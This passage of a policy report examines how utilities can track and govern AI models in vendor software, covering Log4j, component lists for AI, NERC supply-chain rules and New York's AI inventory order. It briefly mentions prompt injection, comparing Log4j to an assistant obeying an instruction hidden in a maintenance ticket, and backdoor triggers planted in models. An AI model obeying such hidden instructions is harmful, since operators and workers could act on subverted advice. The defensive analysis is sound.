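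Such a change needs no update at the plant if the model is hosted, whereas an Orion customer had to install the tampered version, and the installation left a version number behind. As a partial remedy, a utility could borrow wording from a footnote in Vought's memo, which says that agencies asking a cloud platform for a component list should ask for what is running in production. But a list supplied on request describes one moment, so the contract would also need to require notice before the model changes.

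A utility could base that clause on the executive order's reporting terms, but those terms require notice of cyber incidents, which don't include planned model replacements. The utility would have to name model changes separately and set a notice period, such as 30 days, that gives its staff time to repeat their test questions.

### Purchasing power and the town waterworks

The Biden administration planned to use federal purchasing power to make companies build security into software from the start. Vendors often sell the same product to agencies and to towns, so an improvement made for the largest customer can reach the smallest at no extra cost. The method also needs no act of Congress. The attestation form was in use across the government within about three years of the 2021 order, while CIRCIA still has no final rule more than four years after it became law. Lawmakers' long reluctance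 to regulate small water systems strengthens the case for using purchasing power.

Contract terms can also disappear quickly. OMB ended the attestation requirement with a four-paragraph memo, whereas repealing a law would have taken an act of Congress. The government has not always been a careful buyer. Orion was widely used in the US government, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021) reports that a 2020 review of 23 agencies found none had fully adopted the recommended practices for supply-chain risk.

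The main objection is that federal purchasing terms do not bind a city water utility or give it any rights. It cannot demand the form a vendor signed for an agency or enforce the notice requirement in that agency's contract. A small company that sells controllers only to town plants has no federal sales to lose. A vendor could also run a separate service for government customers and give everyone else a different model.

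How much a town gains therefore depends on the safeguard. If federal buyers persuade a vendor to protect its build system, every customer who gets the same software benefits. Notice of a breach or a model change goes only to the customers whose contracts require it. Small utilities could ask for that notice together, since a vendor would find it harder to refuse several hundred towns than one. For instance, the National Rural Water Association, which already helps run the Water Watch Center, could negotiate a standard clause.

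## Log4j: a component nobody had listed

SolarWinds knew who its customers were, and CISA could publish the affected versions of Orion. A year later, in December 2021, a flaw came to light in Log4j, a free software component, and many organizations could not tell whether they had the component. An operator can be just as unsure whether its vendor's software contains a general-purpose model.

### How the flaw worked

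Log4j is a component that Java programs use to keep a log, a record of events such as logins and errors. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organization, and anyone can download it.

In 2013 the volunteers accepted a new feature that let a log message contain a reference to something stored elsewhere, which Log4j would then fetch. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) traces the flaw to this feature. An attack could go like this:

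1. The attacker types a reference to their own server into a field that the program logs, such as the user name on a login page.
2. The login fails, and the program passes the user name to Log4j for the record.
3. Log4j follows the reference, then downloads and runs the attacker's code.

Log4j treated text as instructions when it should only have recorded it, so an attacker needed no password. An AI assistant fails in the same way when it follows an instruction hidden in a maintenance ticket.

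An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, a day before Apache released a fixed version. Government analysts gave it a severity score of 10 out of 10, and within five days the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it. Researchers then found more flaws, and Apache issued three more updates by 28 December, so owners who had upgraded on the first day had to upgrade again.

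### Why owners could not find it

Apache had no customer list, because nobody has to register to download Log4j. Developers had built it into thousands of other packages, which other developers then used in their own products. A water utility might buy a maintenance program that included a reporting tool built with Log4j. The utility never chose Log4j, and the program's vendor may not have known about it either. Common scanning tools often missed copies nested this deeply. Makers of operational technology also use Log4j, according to HSToday's *Cyber Safety Review Board Makes Security Hygiene Software Ecosystem Recommendations*.

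Many organizations therefore had to wait for their vendors to tell them which products were affected. CISA published a list of affected products that anyone could search or add to, so an owner could look up a product by name without knowing what components it contained.

CISA's *ED 22-02* (2021), an emergency directive of 17 December, bound only federal civilian agencies. They had to identify every system that accepted data from the internet and check its software against CISA's list, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA releases emergency directive to mitigate threats caused by Log4j vulnerabilities*. They had until 23 December to update the vulnerable products or take them off their networks, and until 28 December to report, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA Emergency Directive Requires Immediate Mitigation of Log4j Vulnerabilities* (2021). CISA has since closed the directive and moved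 its requirements into a standing directive on flaws that attackers are known to use.

### What the review board found

President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major incidents, modeling it loosely on the body that investigates US plane crashes. Log4j was its first case. The board consulted nearly 80 organizations and individuals and published its findings in July 2022.

One federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its whole response to Log4j on its own networks, including repairs. That is more than 16 years of work for one full-time employee. The board called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for "perhaps a decade or longer". The organizations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j and had staff and procedures ready.

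The damage was smaller than many experts had predicted. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used the flaw, but it warned that its evidence was limited because victims rarely had to report attacks and many organizations did not collect the data.

The board also recommended that regulators use their own powers to enforce CISA's advice. It had heard that repairs sped up after the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, threatened to pursue companies that left consumers' data exposed. The EPA has few such powers over water systems.

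The board has had no members since January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed them all in a memo that cited "eliminating the misuse of resources" (SecurityWeek, *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*). The department also dismissed its AI Safety and Security Board (Axios, *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Senators asked for the review board's return that May (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025), and in September *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) described its future as undecided. It does not appear to have resumed work since, so if a faulty model misled dozens of utilities, no standing board of this kind would investigate.

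### How a component list answers "where is it?"

A software bill of materials lets an organisation find a component with a database query. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which 17 other agencies co-signed in July, sets out what the list should contain. Each component should have a name, producer, version, licence, hash and at least one standard identifier. The list should also record which component includes which, and carry a date and its author's digital signature. Most lists use SPDX or CycloneDX, which are both machine-readable formats.

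With such lists on file, a utility could have searched for Log4j on 10 December 2021 and found the products that contained it within minutes, along with the chain from maintenance program to reporting tool to Log4j. It would then have checked for vendor advisories, because a product with a faulty component can still be safe if it never uses the faulty part.

The 2021 version of these minimum elements covered only top-level components, so a list that met them could have left out a copy of Log4j three layers down. The 2026 version covers every layer.

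### Who must supply a list

In the United States, the clearest duty to list software components falls on makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet. A law passed in December 2022 requires them to include the list when they apply to the FDA to sell a device. The list goes to the agency, so a hospital that wants a copy has to get it from the maker.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, covers far more. Manufacturers must keep a list of at least the top-level components in their technical documentation. This and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the rules on reporting exploited flaws apply from September 2026. Authorities can demand to see the list, but the manufacturer can choose whether to give it to customers.

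Both laws give the component list to the regulator first. A US water utility that buys ordinary control software has no general right to such a list and must ask for it in the contract.

### How far people use them

None of the SBOM users the board interviewed had used their lists to find Log4j. The lists differed in how they described components and often lacked version numbers.

Williams and Migues (2025), in *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, interviewed 61 people at nine software companies with strong security teams. They scored each practice from 0 (not started) to 1 (fully adopted), in steps of 0.25. Even at these companies, delivering SBOMs to customers averaged 0.19. Using the SBOMs that suppliers sent averaged 0.03, which means that one company had begun and the other eight had not. The interviews date from 2022 and 2023, so the figures are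 probably higher now.

Most studies in a 2025 literature review, *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security*, also found no widespread use of software bills of materials. However, *Beyond Compliance* (2026) cites evidence of growing adoption among open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

CISA considers the lists much more accurate than they were in 2021, but *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that different tools could agree on as few as 8% to 13% of the packages in the same software. If that is typical, a utility could find no Log4j in a vendor's list even though the software contains it.

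### Why a model is harder to list

Log4j was a file with a version number, but an assistant that calls a model in the cloud contains no model file, only the code that sends requests to it. A list of the product's files may show that it can contact a model developer's service, but not which model it uses.

The model's name may not identify the version in use either. Developers often offer a short name that always points to their newest version, alongside dated names that each refer to one version until the developer retires it. A vendor that uses the short name gets each new version automatically, so its component list can become wrong without anyone at the vendor changing the product.

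A vendor may also split requests among several models, for example by sending easy questions to a cheap one and hard questions to an expensive one, or by switching suppliers during an outage. A list can name all the models, but the utility still won't know which one answered a particular question about chlorine. It can find out only if the vendor records the model and version with every answer.

CISA recognises part of this problem. It notes that cloud software changes so often that sending a new list for every change could overwhelm both the vendor and the customer. It suggests that customers could instead fetch a snapshot of the current list through an API.

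The developer of a hosted model, unlike the developers of Log4j, can repair or withdraw a faulty version for everybody at once, so no forgotten copies remain. An operator would still need to know which past answers came from that version, especially if staff relied on one to change a setpoint or sign a patient's note. Downloaded models are more like Log4j, because each copy stays in use until its owner replaces it.

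### Component lists for AI

The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies set out the idea of component lists for AI in June 2025 (BSI, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*) and published minimum contents for them in May 2026. CISA's July 2026 document also applies to AI software but adds no fields for it, and refers readers to the G7 work. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the G7 contents, though voluntary, could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act.

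The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts its fields into seven groups. The group on models has 13 fields, and they work less well for a model in the cloud:

| G7 field | Model file that the vendor downloaded | Model that the vendor calls in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Name and producer | Known | Known, if the vendor uses one model |
| Identifier (a key for looking the model up in databases) | Can point to the exact file | May be only the short name the vendor's software uses |
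| Version and date of last update | Fixed until someone installs a new file | Can change without the vendor acting; "unknown" if the developer gives no version |
| Hash value and hash method | The vendor can compute it | "Unknown", because the vendor has no file |
| Description, including weaknesses and the earlier model it came from | From the developer's documents and the vendor's own training records | Only what the developer publishes |
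| Properties, such as type and size | Mostly visible in the file | Often secret |
| Inputs and outputs, training methods, licence, links to documents | Depends on what the developer publishes | The same |

The entry for the earlier model matters most for products like OATI's Genie, whose base model the company has not named publicly. If a vendor trains a downloaded model further and renames it, only this entry links the product to a flaw in the original.

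The other six groups cover the list itself, the system as a whole, the datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. The system fields include every model in the product, but none covers how a vendor divides requests among models. The agencies also discussed recording how much an AI system can decide on its own, but left it out because countries may handle that through safety rules.

Both of the usual list formats can now describe models. SPDX added a section for AI in version 3.0, and OWASP, a software security non-profit, has a free tool that produces lists in the CycloneDX format. According to *ES-Trace* (2026), such tools commonly copy their data from the model card, the page where a developer describes its model. Anything the developer left out is then missing from the list too.

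Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran the OWASP tool on 97,940 models from Hugging Face, the largest site for downloadable models. They kept only models with more than 100 downloads. The lists it produced scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness. Every list gave the model's name and version, and 73% gave a licence, but only 39% named any training data. The fields that come from model cards, such as limitations and test results, were about 20% complete.

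These results are better than the average score implies for a utility that only wants to find a faulty model, because it would search the name and version fields. They are much less useful to a buyer who wants to know a model's weaknesses before choosing a product. The study also covers only downloadable models, which are easier to list.

### An illustrative search through 200 products

The numbers in this example are invented. A utility has 200 software products, and a developer announces that one version of its model gives dangerous advice about pumps. The utility needs to know which products call that version. Asking a vendor takes an hour and a half, including reminders. One vendor in five never answers, and staff then spend four hours examining that vendor's product themselves.

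With no lists, the utility has to ask about all 200 products.

With ordinary SBOMs, the utility can search for code that runs a model or contacts one. The search clears 110 products and flags 50. Another 40 run in their vendors' clouds and have no SBOM, so the utility has 90 products to ask about.

With lists that give the model and version, the utility finds six products that use the faulty version. Ten more entries are marked "unknown" or give only a short name that can refer to different versions, so the utility asks about those.

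| Hours of work | No list | Ordinary SBOM | List with model and version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the lists | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Asking vendors | 300 | 135 | 15 |
| Examining products when vendors don't answer | 160 | 72 | 8 |
| **Total** | **460** | **208** | **24** |

Two people working full time would need almost six weeks without lists and a day and a half with the best ones. During those six weeks, staff might keep following the bad advice.

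The lists also take time to maintain. If each product takes 15 minutes a year, the utility spends 50 hours a year to save 436 hours in an emergency, which is worthwhile if such an emergency happens at least once every eight or nine years. The saving also depends on accurate lists. If a vendor's list omits the faulty model, the search misses the product without warning, whereas a phone call might have revealed the model. To check for such omissions, the utility could spend another 15 hours asking ten vendors whose products the search had cleared.

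### The objection that nobody reads them

Critics can fairly call component lists paperwork. The security teams in Williams and Migues' study barely used them, and the board's interviewees did not turn to them even during the Log4j emergency. ONC gave a similar reason for dropping its model card, saying that clinicians rarely opened it.

The comparison with the model card is weaker than it looks. The card could help only if a clinician read it during ordinary work, while a component list can sit in a database for years and then prove useful enough in one afternoon to justify the effort of making it. The Log4j evidence is also very early. The US government had published its first minimum contents for SBOMs only five months before the flaw became public, so few owners could have had a complete set.

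But a list helps on that afternoon only if someone has collected it, kept it current and loaded it into a program that can search it. The G7 agencies themselves write that a list is not enough unless it is connected to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. A large power company can arrange this, but a town waterworks with one operator probably can't, so sending it 30 component lists would not help much.

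Small operators would gain more from the other tool the Log4j response produced, a public list of affected products. CISA and outside researchers compiled it once, and anyone could look up a product by its trade name. A similar list for a faulty model would need vendors to say which models their products call. Vendors had good reason to answer in 2021 because customers everywhere were asking about the same flaw. They might feel less pressure to answer questions about a model that gives poor advice but doesn't let hackers in.

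## The North American grid's supply-chain rules

CIP-013, a standard that took effect on 1 October 2020, requires the companies that run the North American power grid to raise security with their vendors whenever they buy for an important system. It is probably the strictest procurement rule in US infrastructure, but it does not mention AI, and it covers an AI assistant only if the assistant is close enough to the live grid.

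### Who writes the rules and whom they bind

Congress gave FERC authority over the reliability of the grid, and FERC certified NERC, a non-profit corporation, to write and enforce the standards. Industry experts draft a standard, grid companies vote on it, and NERC submits it to FERC, whose approval makes it mandatory. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, as it did for supply chains in Order 912 (FERC, 2025).

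Regional bodies such as Texas RE and ReliabilityFirst carry out most of the audits. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. Most Canadian provinces apply NERC's standards under their own laws.

NERC's cybersecurity standards bind users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, according to a FERC notice (2026). Rosemond (2025), in *Cyber Security*, lists seven kinds of organization covered by CIP-013, including the owners and operators of power stations and transmission lines. A company that only sells software to these organizations is not on the list. FERC and NERC cannot audit or fine it, so they regulate how its customers buy.

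### The 15-minute test

NERC's cybersecurity standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, cover only some of a grid company's computers. Under NERC's glossary, a programmable device, including its software and data, is in scope if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid relies on. This applies even if a spare line or generator would take over.

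The company then rates each system that passes as high, medium or low impact. The main control centres of large grid operators count as high, and CIP-013 applies only to high- and medium-impact systems. The company makes these judgments itself, and auditors can challenge them later.

The table applies the test to four hypothetical assistants. The classifications are unofficial, because neither FERC nor NERC appears to have published a ruling on any such assistant.

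| Assistant | Effect within 15 minutes? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the next day's outage requests on a separate network | No. Staff have hours to correct an error, and engineers study the outages separately | Outside CIP-013 |
| Does the same job on the control centre's protected network | No, but an intruder could use it to reach systems that pass the test | A "protected cyber asset", which CIP-013 does not yet cover |
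| Advises operators in real time on overloads and switching | Possibly, if operators act on the advice at once | Probably covered, and high impact in a large control centre |
| Summarises live alarms that operators can also see on their usual screen | Arguable | Depends on how far operators rely on it |

Genie, the assistant at California's grid operator, mostly does the first job. Its Recon agent, which monitors critical outages, is closer to the line.

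The alarm assistant is the hardest to classify. If it left an overloaded line out of its summary during a storm and the line tripped ten minutes later, the company could argue that the assistant is only a convenience, because the original alarm was on the screen all along. That argument gets weaker as operators stop reading the full list, so the classification would have to change with their habits even if the software stayed the same.

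A tool that can send commands to breakers would pass the test easily, because misuse counts as well as failure.

### CIP-013 clause by clause

CIP-013 requires a grid company to write a plan for managing supply-chain risk, carry it out, and have a senior manager approve it at least every 15 months. The version now in force is CIP-013-2.

The plan has two parts. One covers planning: the company needs a process for assessing the security risks of buying and installing a vendor's products, and of moving from one vendor to another. The other covers the purchase itself. NERC's *CIP-013-3* (2022), a draft of the next version, keeps the six items that the process must address:

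- notice from the vendor of security incidents involving its products or services;
- coordination between vendor and customer in responding to those incidents;
- notice when a vendor's employee should no longer have access to the customer's systems or site;
- disclosure of known vulnerabilities in the products;
- verification that software and patches are genuine and unaltered;
- control of remote access that the vendor starts.

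A utility can address an item without getting the vendor to agree to it. Under a note in the standard, companies need not renegotiate existing contracts, and the requirement to carry out the plan does not cover a contract's actual terms or whether the vendor keeps to them. NERC confirms in its answers to industry questions that new contracts do not need any specific provision either. A utility could therefore ask for notice of incidents, be refused, record how it will manage the risk, and still comply.

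The note follows from the limits of FERC's authority. FERC has no power to fine a software company that breaks a promise to a utility, and fining the utility instead would be harsh. The rule therefore requires utilities to question their software vendors, who are not obliged to answer.

When a product contains a general-purpose model, the buyer's most useful request is for notice when the vendor replaces that model, but none of the six items requires it. A planned replacement is not a security incident, and a new model that gives worse switching advice is probably not a vulnerability as security teams use the term.

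A utility can go further in its own plan by making model names, version numbers and 30 days' notice of changes part of its purchasing process. Auditors would then check whether it followed that process.

### Verifying software and controlling changes

CIP-010 governs changes to systems that are already running. For each covered system, the utility keeps a baseline record of the operating system, installed programs and their versions, open network ports and security patches. It must authorize and document any change from that baseline. For high-impact systems, it must also test changes before they go live and check for unauthorized ones at least every 35 days.

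Before installing new software or a patch, the utility must check that it came from the real source and that nobody altered it on the way. Comparing a hash or a digital signature does both. The duty applies only where the source offers a way to check. It covers older systems as well as new purchases, according to NERC's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

A tampered update would pass both checks if the vendor had signed it, as SolarWinds did. A model that someone poisoned before the vendor downloaded it would also pass.

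CIP-010 works best for a model that runs on the utility's own machines. If the vendor sends a new model file, the installed software no longer matches the baseline, so the utility has to authorize and verify the change like any other. The required test covers whether security controls still work, but not the quality of the model's answers.

If the model runs in the vendor's data centre, the baseline may record only the program that contacts it, so the baseline may stay the same when the model changes. In *AI Change Management for Utilities*, Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on grid security, names two more changes that a utility's process may miss: features that vendors turn on in products already approved, and new data feeds that staff attach to tools already in use.

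### Sensitive grid information

Separate rules protect information that could help someone attack a covered system, such as network diagrams, lists of addresses and security settings. NERC calls this BES Cyber System Information, or BCSI. An assistant that does not meet the 15-minute test can still fall under these rules if staff paste a network diagram into it.

CIP-011 requires a utility to identify sensitive information about its grid control systems and protect it wherever it is stored or used. CIP-004 requires the utility to authorize each person's access, review it regularly and revoke it when they leave. Revised versions took effect on 1 January 2024 and allow other methods of protection, such as encryption, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026). A person has access only if they can both obtain the information and use it, so a utility can store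 encrypted files with a cloud company that does not hold the key.

That solution works for storage but much less well for a language model, which normally needs readable text to answer questions about it. A host running the model has to decrypt the diagram first, at least inside its own machines. The utility would then need to show who at the host, the vendor and the model developer could see it. Running the model on the utility's own server avoids most of the problem.

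Supply-chain risk remains an audit priority. NERC's 2027 audit plan cuts its list of main risks from seven to five and places supply-chain risk under a single security heading, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*.

### What FERC found missing in 2025

FERC's own auditors had found weaknesses in utilities' supply-chain plans by 2023. In September 2024 the commission proposed to close the gaps, and in Order 912, issued on 18 September 2025, it adopted most of its proposal. It found four gaps:

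1. No time limit applied between assessing a product and installing it. Equipment could sit in a warehouse for years and go into service on an old assessment.
2. Utilities had no duty to reassess a vendor or product after the contract began.
3. They had no duty to document, track and respond to every risk that they found.
4. Protected cyber assets received little supply-chain protection, although an attacker could use one to get around the network's defences.

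FERC dropped a fifth proposal, which would have required utilities to have steps for checking that vendors' answers were complete and accurate. Utilities said at a March 2025 workshop and in written comments that auditors could not judge compliance fairly, that outside audits were expensive and not always available, and that utilities had little leverage over vendors. FERC agreed that relying on unchecked answers is a security risk, but found the practical objections persuasive.

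That decision matters more for AI than for most products, because an engineer can open a relay and test it against its specification, but a buyer who wants to know which model an assistant uses, or how often it is wrong, usually has to rely on the vendor's answer.

The order gave NERC 18 months, but two of its paragraphs differ on whether that period began when FERC issued the order or when the order took effect in November 2025. NERC is working to a deadline of 21 May 2027.

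### CIP-013-4 and a model that changes every month

NERC has responded with a draft called CIP-013-4. Johnson (2026), in *2025-06 Project Update*, gives the new wording as of that spring. The plan would have to cover protected cyber assets, spare equipment and emergency repairs. Utilities would have to record each risk they found and what they did about it. Before putting a product into service, they would also have to repeat any assessment more than 24 months old for high-impact systems, or 36 months for medium-impact ones.

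These periods only limit how old an assessment can be on the day the product goes into service. After that, each utility sets its own interval for reassessing the product, which may vary with the type of product and the risk, according to NERC's *Project 2025-06 FAQ Document* (2026). A utility's plan may also require a new assessment after an event such as a change in the vendor's ownership.

Suppose a utility assesses a real-time assistant in January 2030 and puts it into service in June. Five months have passed, so the utility doesn't need to assess it again. The utility's plan requires a review every 36 months, so the next one is due in January 2033. If the vendor moves to a new model every month, the assistant will have changed about 36 times since the assessment.

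If the new models arrive as files, CIP-010 would catch each change but not a drop in accuracy. If the vendor hosts them, neither standard would require the utility to notice.

Under the draft, a utility could list "new model version" in its plan as a trigger for a new assessment. NERC's example of one assessment covering several devices assumes that they all have the same hardware and firmware version, which also suggests that versions matter. But the trigger works only if someone tells the utility that the model has changed, and the draft does not require the vendor to do so.

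NERC planned to open the first comment period and ballot on the standard on 26 May 2026. The drafting team still had meetings scheduled through 20 August, according to Texas RE. The standard does not appear to have reached FERC by early December. It would take effect at the start of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 18 months after approval. If FERC approved it in November 2027, it would apply to utilities from July 2029, almost five years after FERC made its proposal.

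The version before it, CIP-013-3, has already been approved. It takes effect on 1 July 2028 along with a new CIP-010, and utilities may adopt both early, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026). Those revisions deal with virtual machines, several of which can share one physical computer.

### Cloud systems and the 100-series

Current standards assume that a utility owns and controls the hardware that runs its critical systems. A utility cannot easily show an auditor the baseline configuration of a machine in another company's data centre. This difficulty has probably kept hosted language models out of covered systems more effectively than any rule about AI would have.

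NERC's proposed "100-series" would accommodate cloud computing by adding a second set of standards alongside the existing ones, and a utility would choose between the two for each system (Morgan Lewis, *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The new set would state the security results a utility must achieve and let it choose the methods. NERC also proposes a standard specifically for cloud services, which would divide responsibility between the utility and the provider and cover data held in other countries. NERC had no draft of that standard in April 2026.

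Cloud providers hold much of the evidence that their systems are secure. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, therefore expects contracts to matter more, and lists openness about changes among the terms that utilities may need. For an assistant built on a hosted model, such a term could require notice before the model changes.

The proposal could help AI vendors but make auditors' work harder. A goal such as "detect changes that affect reliability" might cover a model replacement that the current baseline misses. But if the goal mentions only security, the 100-series would allow hosted models in control rooms without closing that gap. The wording is not settled. NERC took informal comments on the project until 21 August 2026, according to Texas RE, and aims to finish by the end of 2027.

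### What FERC and NERC have said about AI

FERC's general position is that the CIP standards specify required results without naming technologies. On that view, an AI assistant needs no rule of its own, because any tool that could harm the grid within 15 minutes is in scope, whatever technology it uses. Neither the directives in Order 912 nor Johnson's outline of CIP-013-4 mentions AI.

In January 2026 NERC released a roadmap for the CIP standards. NERC staff and industry experts built a register of security risks, surveyed the industry to rank them, and compared the results with existing standards and current projects (NERC, 2026). This process could lead to a rule on AI vendors, but the roadmap itself is not binding.

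Much of NERC's other recent work on AI concerns electricity demand. Data centres, including those that run AI, draw large amounts of power and can disturb the grid if they disconnect suddenly. In 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert about these large loads, and it is writing three standards on them. The alert and the standards do not address AI used as software in grid control rooms.

Technology-neutral rules have an advantage, since a standard written for chatbots in 2023 would already be out of date. Their weakness is that they depend on old terms fitting new technology. "Incident", "vulnerability" and "baseline" all describe software that behaves the same way until someone changes it.

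### The order on foreign equipment

President Trump's order of 26 August 2026, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure* (White House, 2026), adds a ban on buying or installing foreign-produced grid equipment where the Secretary of Energy finds certain risks. According to Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026*, those risks can come from software, digital services or remote access as well as hardware, if a covered foreign country controls the supplier.

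A general-purpose model from such a country might therefore count against a control-room product that contains it, but the order does not settle the point. Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* reports that in September the Energy Department had not yet said which countries or companies it would cover and was asking industry how to define "foreign-produced". The department has until 24 December to publish rules. Unlike CIP-013, the order lets the Secretary tell utilities to disconnect or remove equipment they already own, after weighing the effect on reliability. Doing so protects against tampering but can also cause a sudden loss of access.

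A similar 2020 order lapsed the following year without producing any rules. The new order leaves out distribution networks and transmission lines below 69 kilovolts, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026).

### The CIP standards against the five failures

| Failure | What the standards do for a covered system | What they leave open |
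|---|---|---|
| Wrong output that someone acts on | Nothing directly; no CIP standard tests the accuracy of advice | Error rates, omissions, and how far staff rely on the tool |
| Unannounced change | Control changes to software on the utility's machines | Hosted models and features that a vendor switches on remotely |
| Tampering | Require checks on updates, control of vendors' remote access and a process for incident notices | Triggers planted before the vendor got the model; instructions hidden in text |
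| One fault at many operators | Make each utility assess its own vendors | A count of how many utilities depend on the same model |
| Loss of access | Require recovery plans and an assessment of the risks of changing vendor | Advisory tools outside the 15-minute test |

The supply-chain rules are strongest against tampering because Congress, FERC and NERC designed them with attackers in mind. A separate safeguard against wrong advice from an AI model comes from NERC's operating standards, which require grid operators to assess the condition of the live system at least every 30 minutes, whichever software they use. These assessments could expose the effects of a bad recommendation after someone has acted on it.

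Because the rules work through individual utilities, their largest gap is faults that many utilities share. MRO enforces NERC's standards in the middle of the continent. Its *Supply Chain Compromise* rates supply-chain compromise a high risk partly because utilities share vendors, and cites the 2024 CrowdStrike update as an example. If fifty utilities each assessed their own vendors, the separate assessments would not reveal that all the vendors used the same model.

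Several participants at FERC's workshop wanted a central library of vendor information, mainly to avoid asking every vendor the same questions. FERC encouraged NERC to consider the idea but did not order it. A library that recorded the model inside each product would also show how many products rely on the same model.

### Cost and flexibility

FERC estimates that reporting and record-keeping for all its CIP standards takes 1,492 US organizations 833,369 hours and costs them about $64.4 million a year, according to PolicyRisk. That averages about 560 hours and $43,000 each, though a large transmission company must spend far more than a small one. These figures exclude the cost of the security itself.

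Testing a model that changes would add to the paperwork burden. The fifty-question test suggested earlier for a water plant takes a little over eight hours. A utility that repeated it every month would spend about 100 hours a year on one assistant, nearly a fifth of the average paperwork burden. That may be reasonable for a tool that advises operators in real time, but not for one that looks up manuals.

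Industry mainly asks for flexibility. In comments on Order 912, Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing to utilities, argued that fixed dates could miss sudden changes in risk and preferred continuous monitoring. Idaho Power worried that a prescribed timetable would make purchasing harder. A group of trade associations feared that a utility might be unable to install a spare part after a breakdown because the assessment had expired. They also asked what a utility should do if a review found a problem mid-contract, since replacing the vendor is often not feasible.

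The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells and transmits electricity in the Northwest, could accept 36 months where the vendor had not changed. The draft adopts that period for medium-impact systems. FERC sided with industry on most points but kept a maximum period in case a utility's own triggers never went off.

Industry is right that events are better triggers than dates for reviewing AI, because a model can change the week after a review. But the same companies told FERC that they lack leverage over vendors, and an event trigger depends on vendors reporting the event. NERC could address both concerns by adding model changes to the six procurement items. Every covered utility would then have to raise model changes with its vendors, though vendors could still refuse to report them.

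### The companies outside the regime

Most of the wires that reach homes belong to local distribution networks, which the standards largely leave out. CIP-013 covers distribution companies only for certain equipment that protects or restores the wider grid, and it exempts any company with no high- or medium-impact systems (NERC, *CIP-013-1*, the original version). Low-impact sites on the bulk grid must follow rules on vendors' remote access but not the full supply-chain requirements. The advocacy group Secure the Grid asked FERC to include equipment at these sites in Order 912, but the commission declined, saying it did not have enough evidence.

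Limiting the CIP standards to systems that could disturb the grid made sense when the concern was one control centre causing a regional blackout. But a general-purpose model can put the same weakness into hundreds of small companies, none of which could disturb the grid alone. If an AI assistant displayed live lines as dead to crews at 200 local utilities, workers would be in danger, but the grid would stay stable and no CIP standard would apply.

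State utility commissions oversee most privately owned distribution companies, and New York's has ordered the utilities it regulates to list the AI they use.

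## New York's order that utilities list their AI

State utility commissions supervise many of the local electricity companies that federal grid standards don't cover, along with many gas and water suppliers. On 17 September 2026, New York's commission opened Case 26-M-0552 and gave 12 electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to report every use of AI and the policies that govern it.

### What a state utility commission does

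Rival power companies rarely run wires down the same street, so customers usually can't leave a company that overcharges or neglects its equipment. States therefore let one company serve an area and supervise it. *The Hidden Regulators*, from the New York University research centre CSMaP, describes utility commissions as public bodies that set the prices utilities can charge, approve upgrades and make rules for how utilities operate. CSMaP is mainly interested in the commissions' influence over data centres, which use a lot of power, while New York's order concerns the AI that utilities use themselves.

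State law gives the New York Public Service Commission the mission of ensuring "safe and reliable service at just and reasonable rates", according to the New York State Senate's *Public Service Commission’s Proceedings* (2025). The commission told legislators in January 2026 that this mandate had not changed in nearly 120 years. The wording covers software as well as pipes and substations, so the commission did not need a new AI law before asking whether an AI assistant makes service less safe.

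The New York Public Service Commission acts through formal proceedings. In a rate case it decides what a utility may charge, and in a generic proceeding it considers a policy that affects many utilities at once. Department of Public Service staff prepare the work and present it to the commissioners, who vote.

Commissions mainly supervise privately owned companies. A town-owned waterworks usually answers to the town council, so the New York order does little for small public systems like those that hackers attacked in July 2026.

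### The two filings

The order directs the 12 utilities, which include Con Edison, National Grid, New York State Electric & Gas and Central Hudson, to make two filings by 16 November 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026):

1. An inventory of all AI use cases in the utility's operations. For each one, the utility must describe the AI system, what it is for and how closely people oversee it.
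2. The policies, procedures and protocols that govern the utility's use of AI. These include how it verifies results, tests a system before use, lets staff override it and protects customers' data.

The order defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of goals that people set, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The definition covers both a ten-year-old program that forecasts demand and an assistant, built on a general-purpose model, that recommends which outage to repair first.

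The order probably covers tools that only write text, though this is less clear. It names hallucinations among the risks that worry the commission, and hallucination is mostly a problem of generative models. But a utility could argue that software which only summarises crews' notes makes no prediction, recommendation or decision. The EU's AI Act has a similar definition that also lists "content" as an output, while New York's does not. The other risks named in the order include bias, cyberattacks, configuration errors and "functional brittleness".

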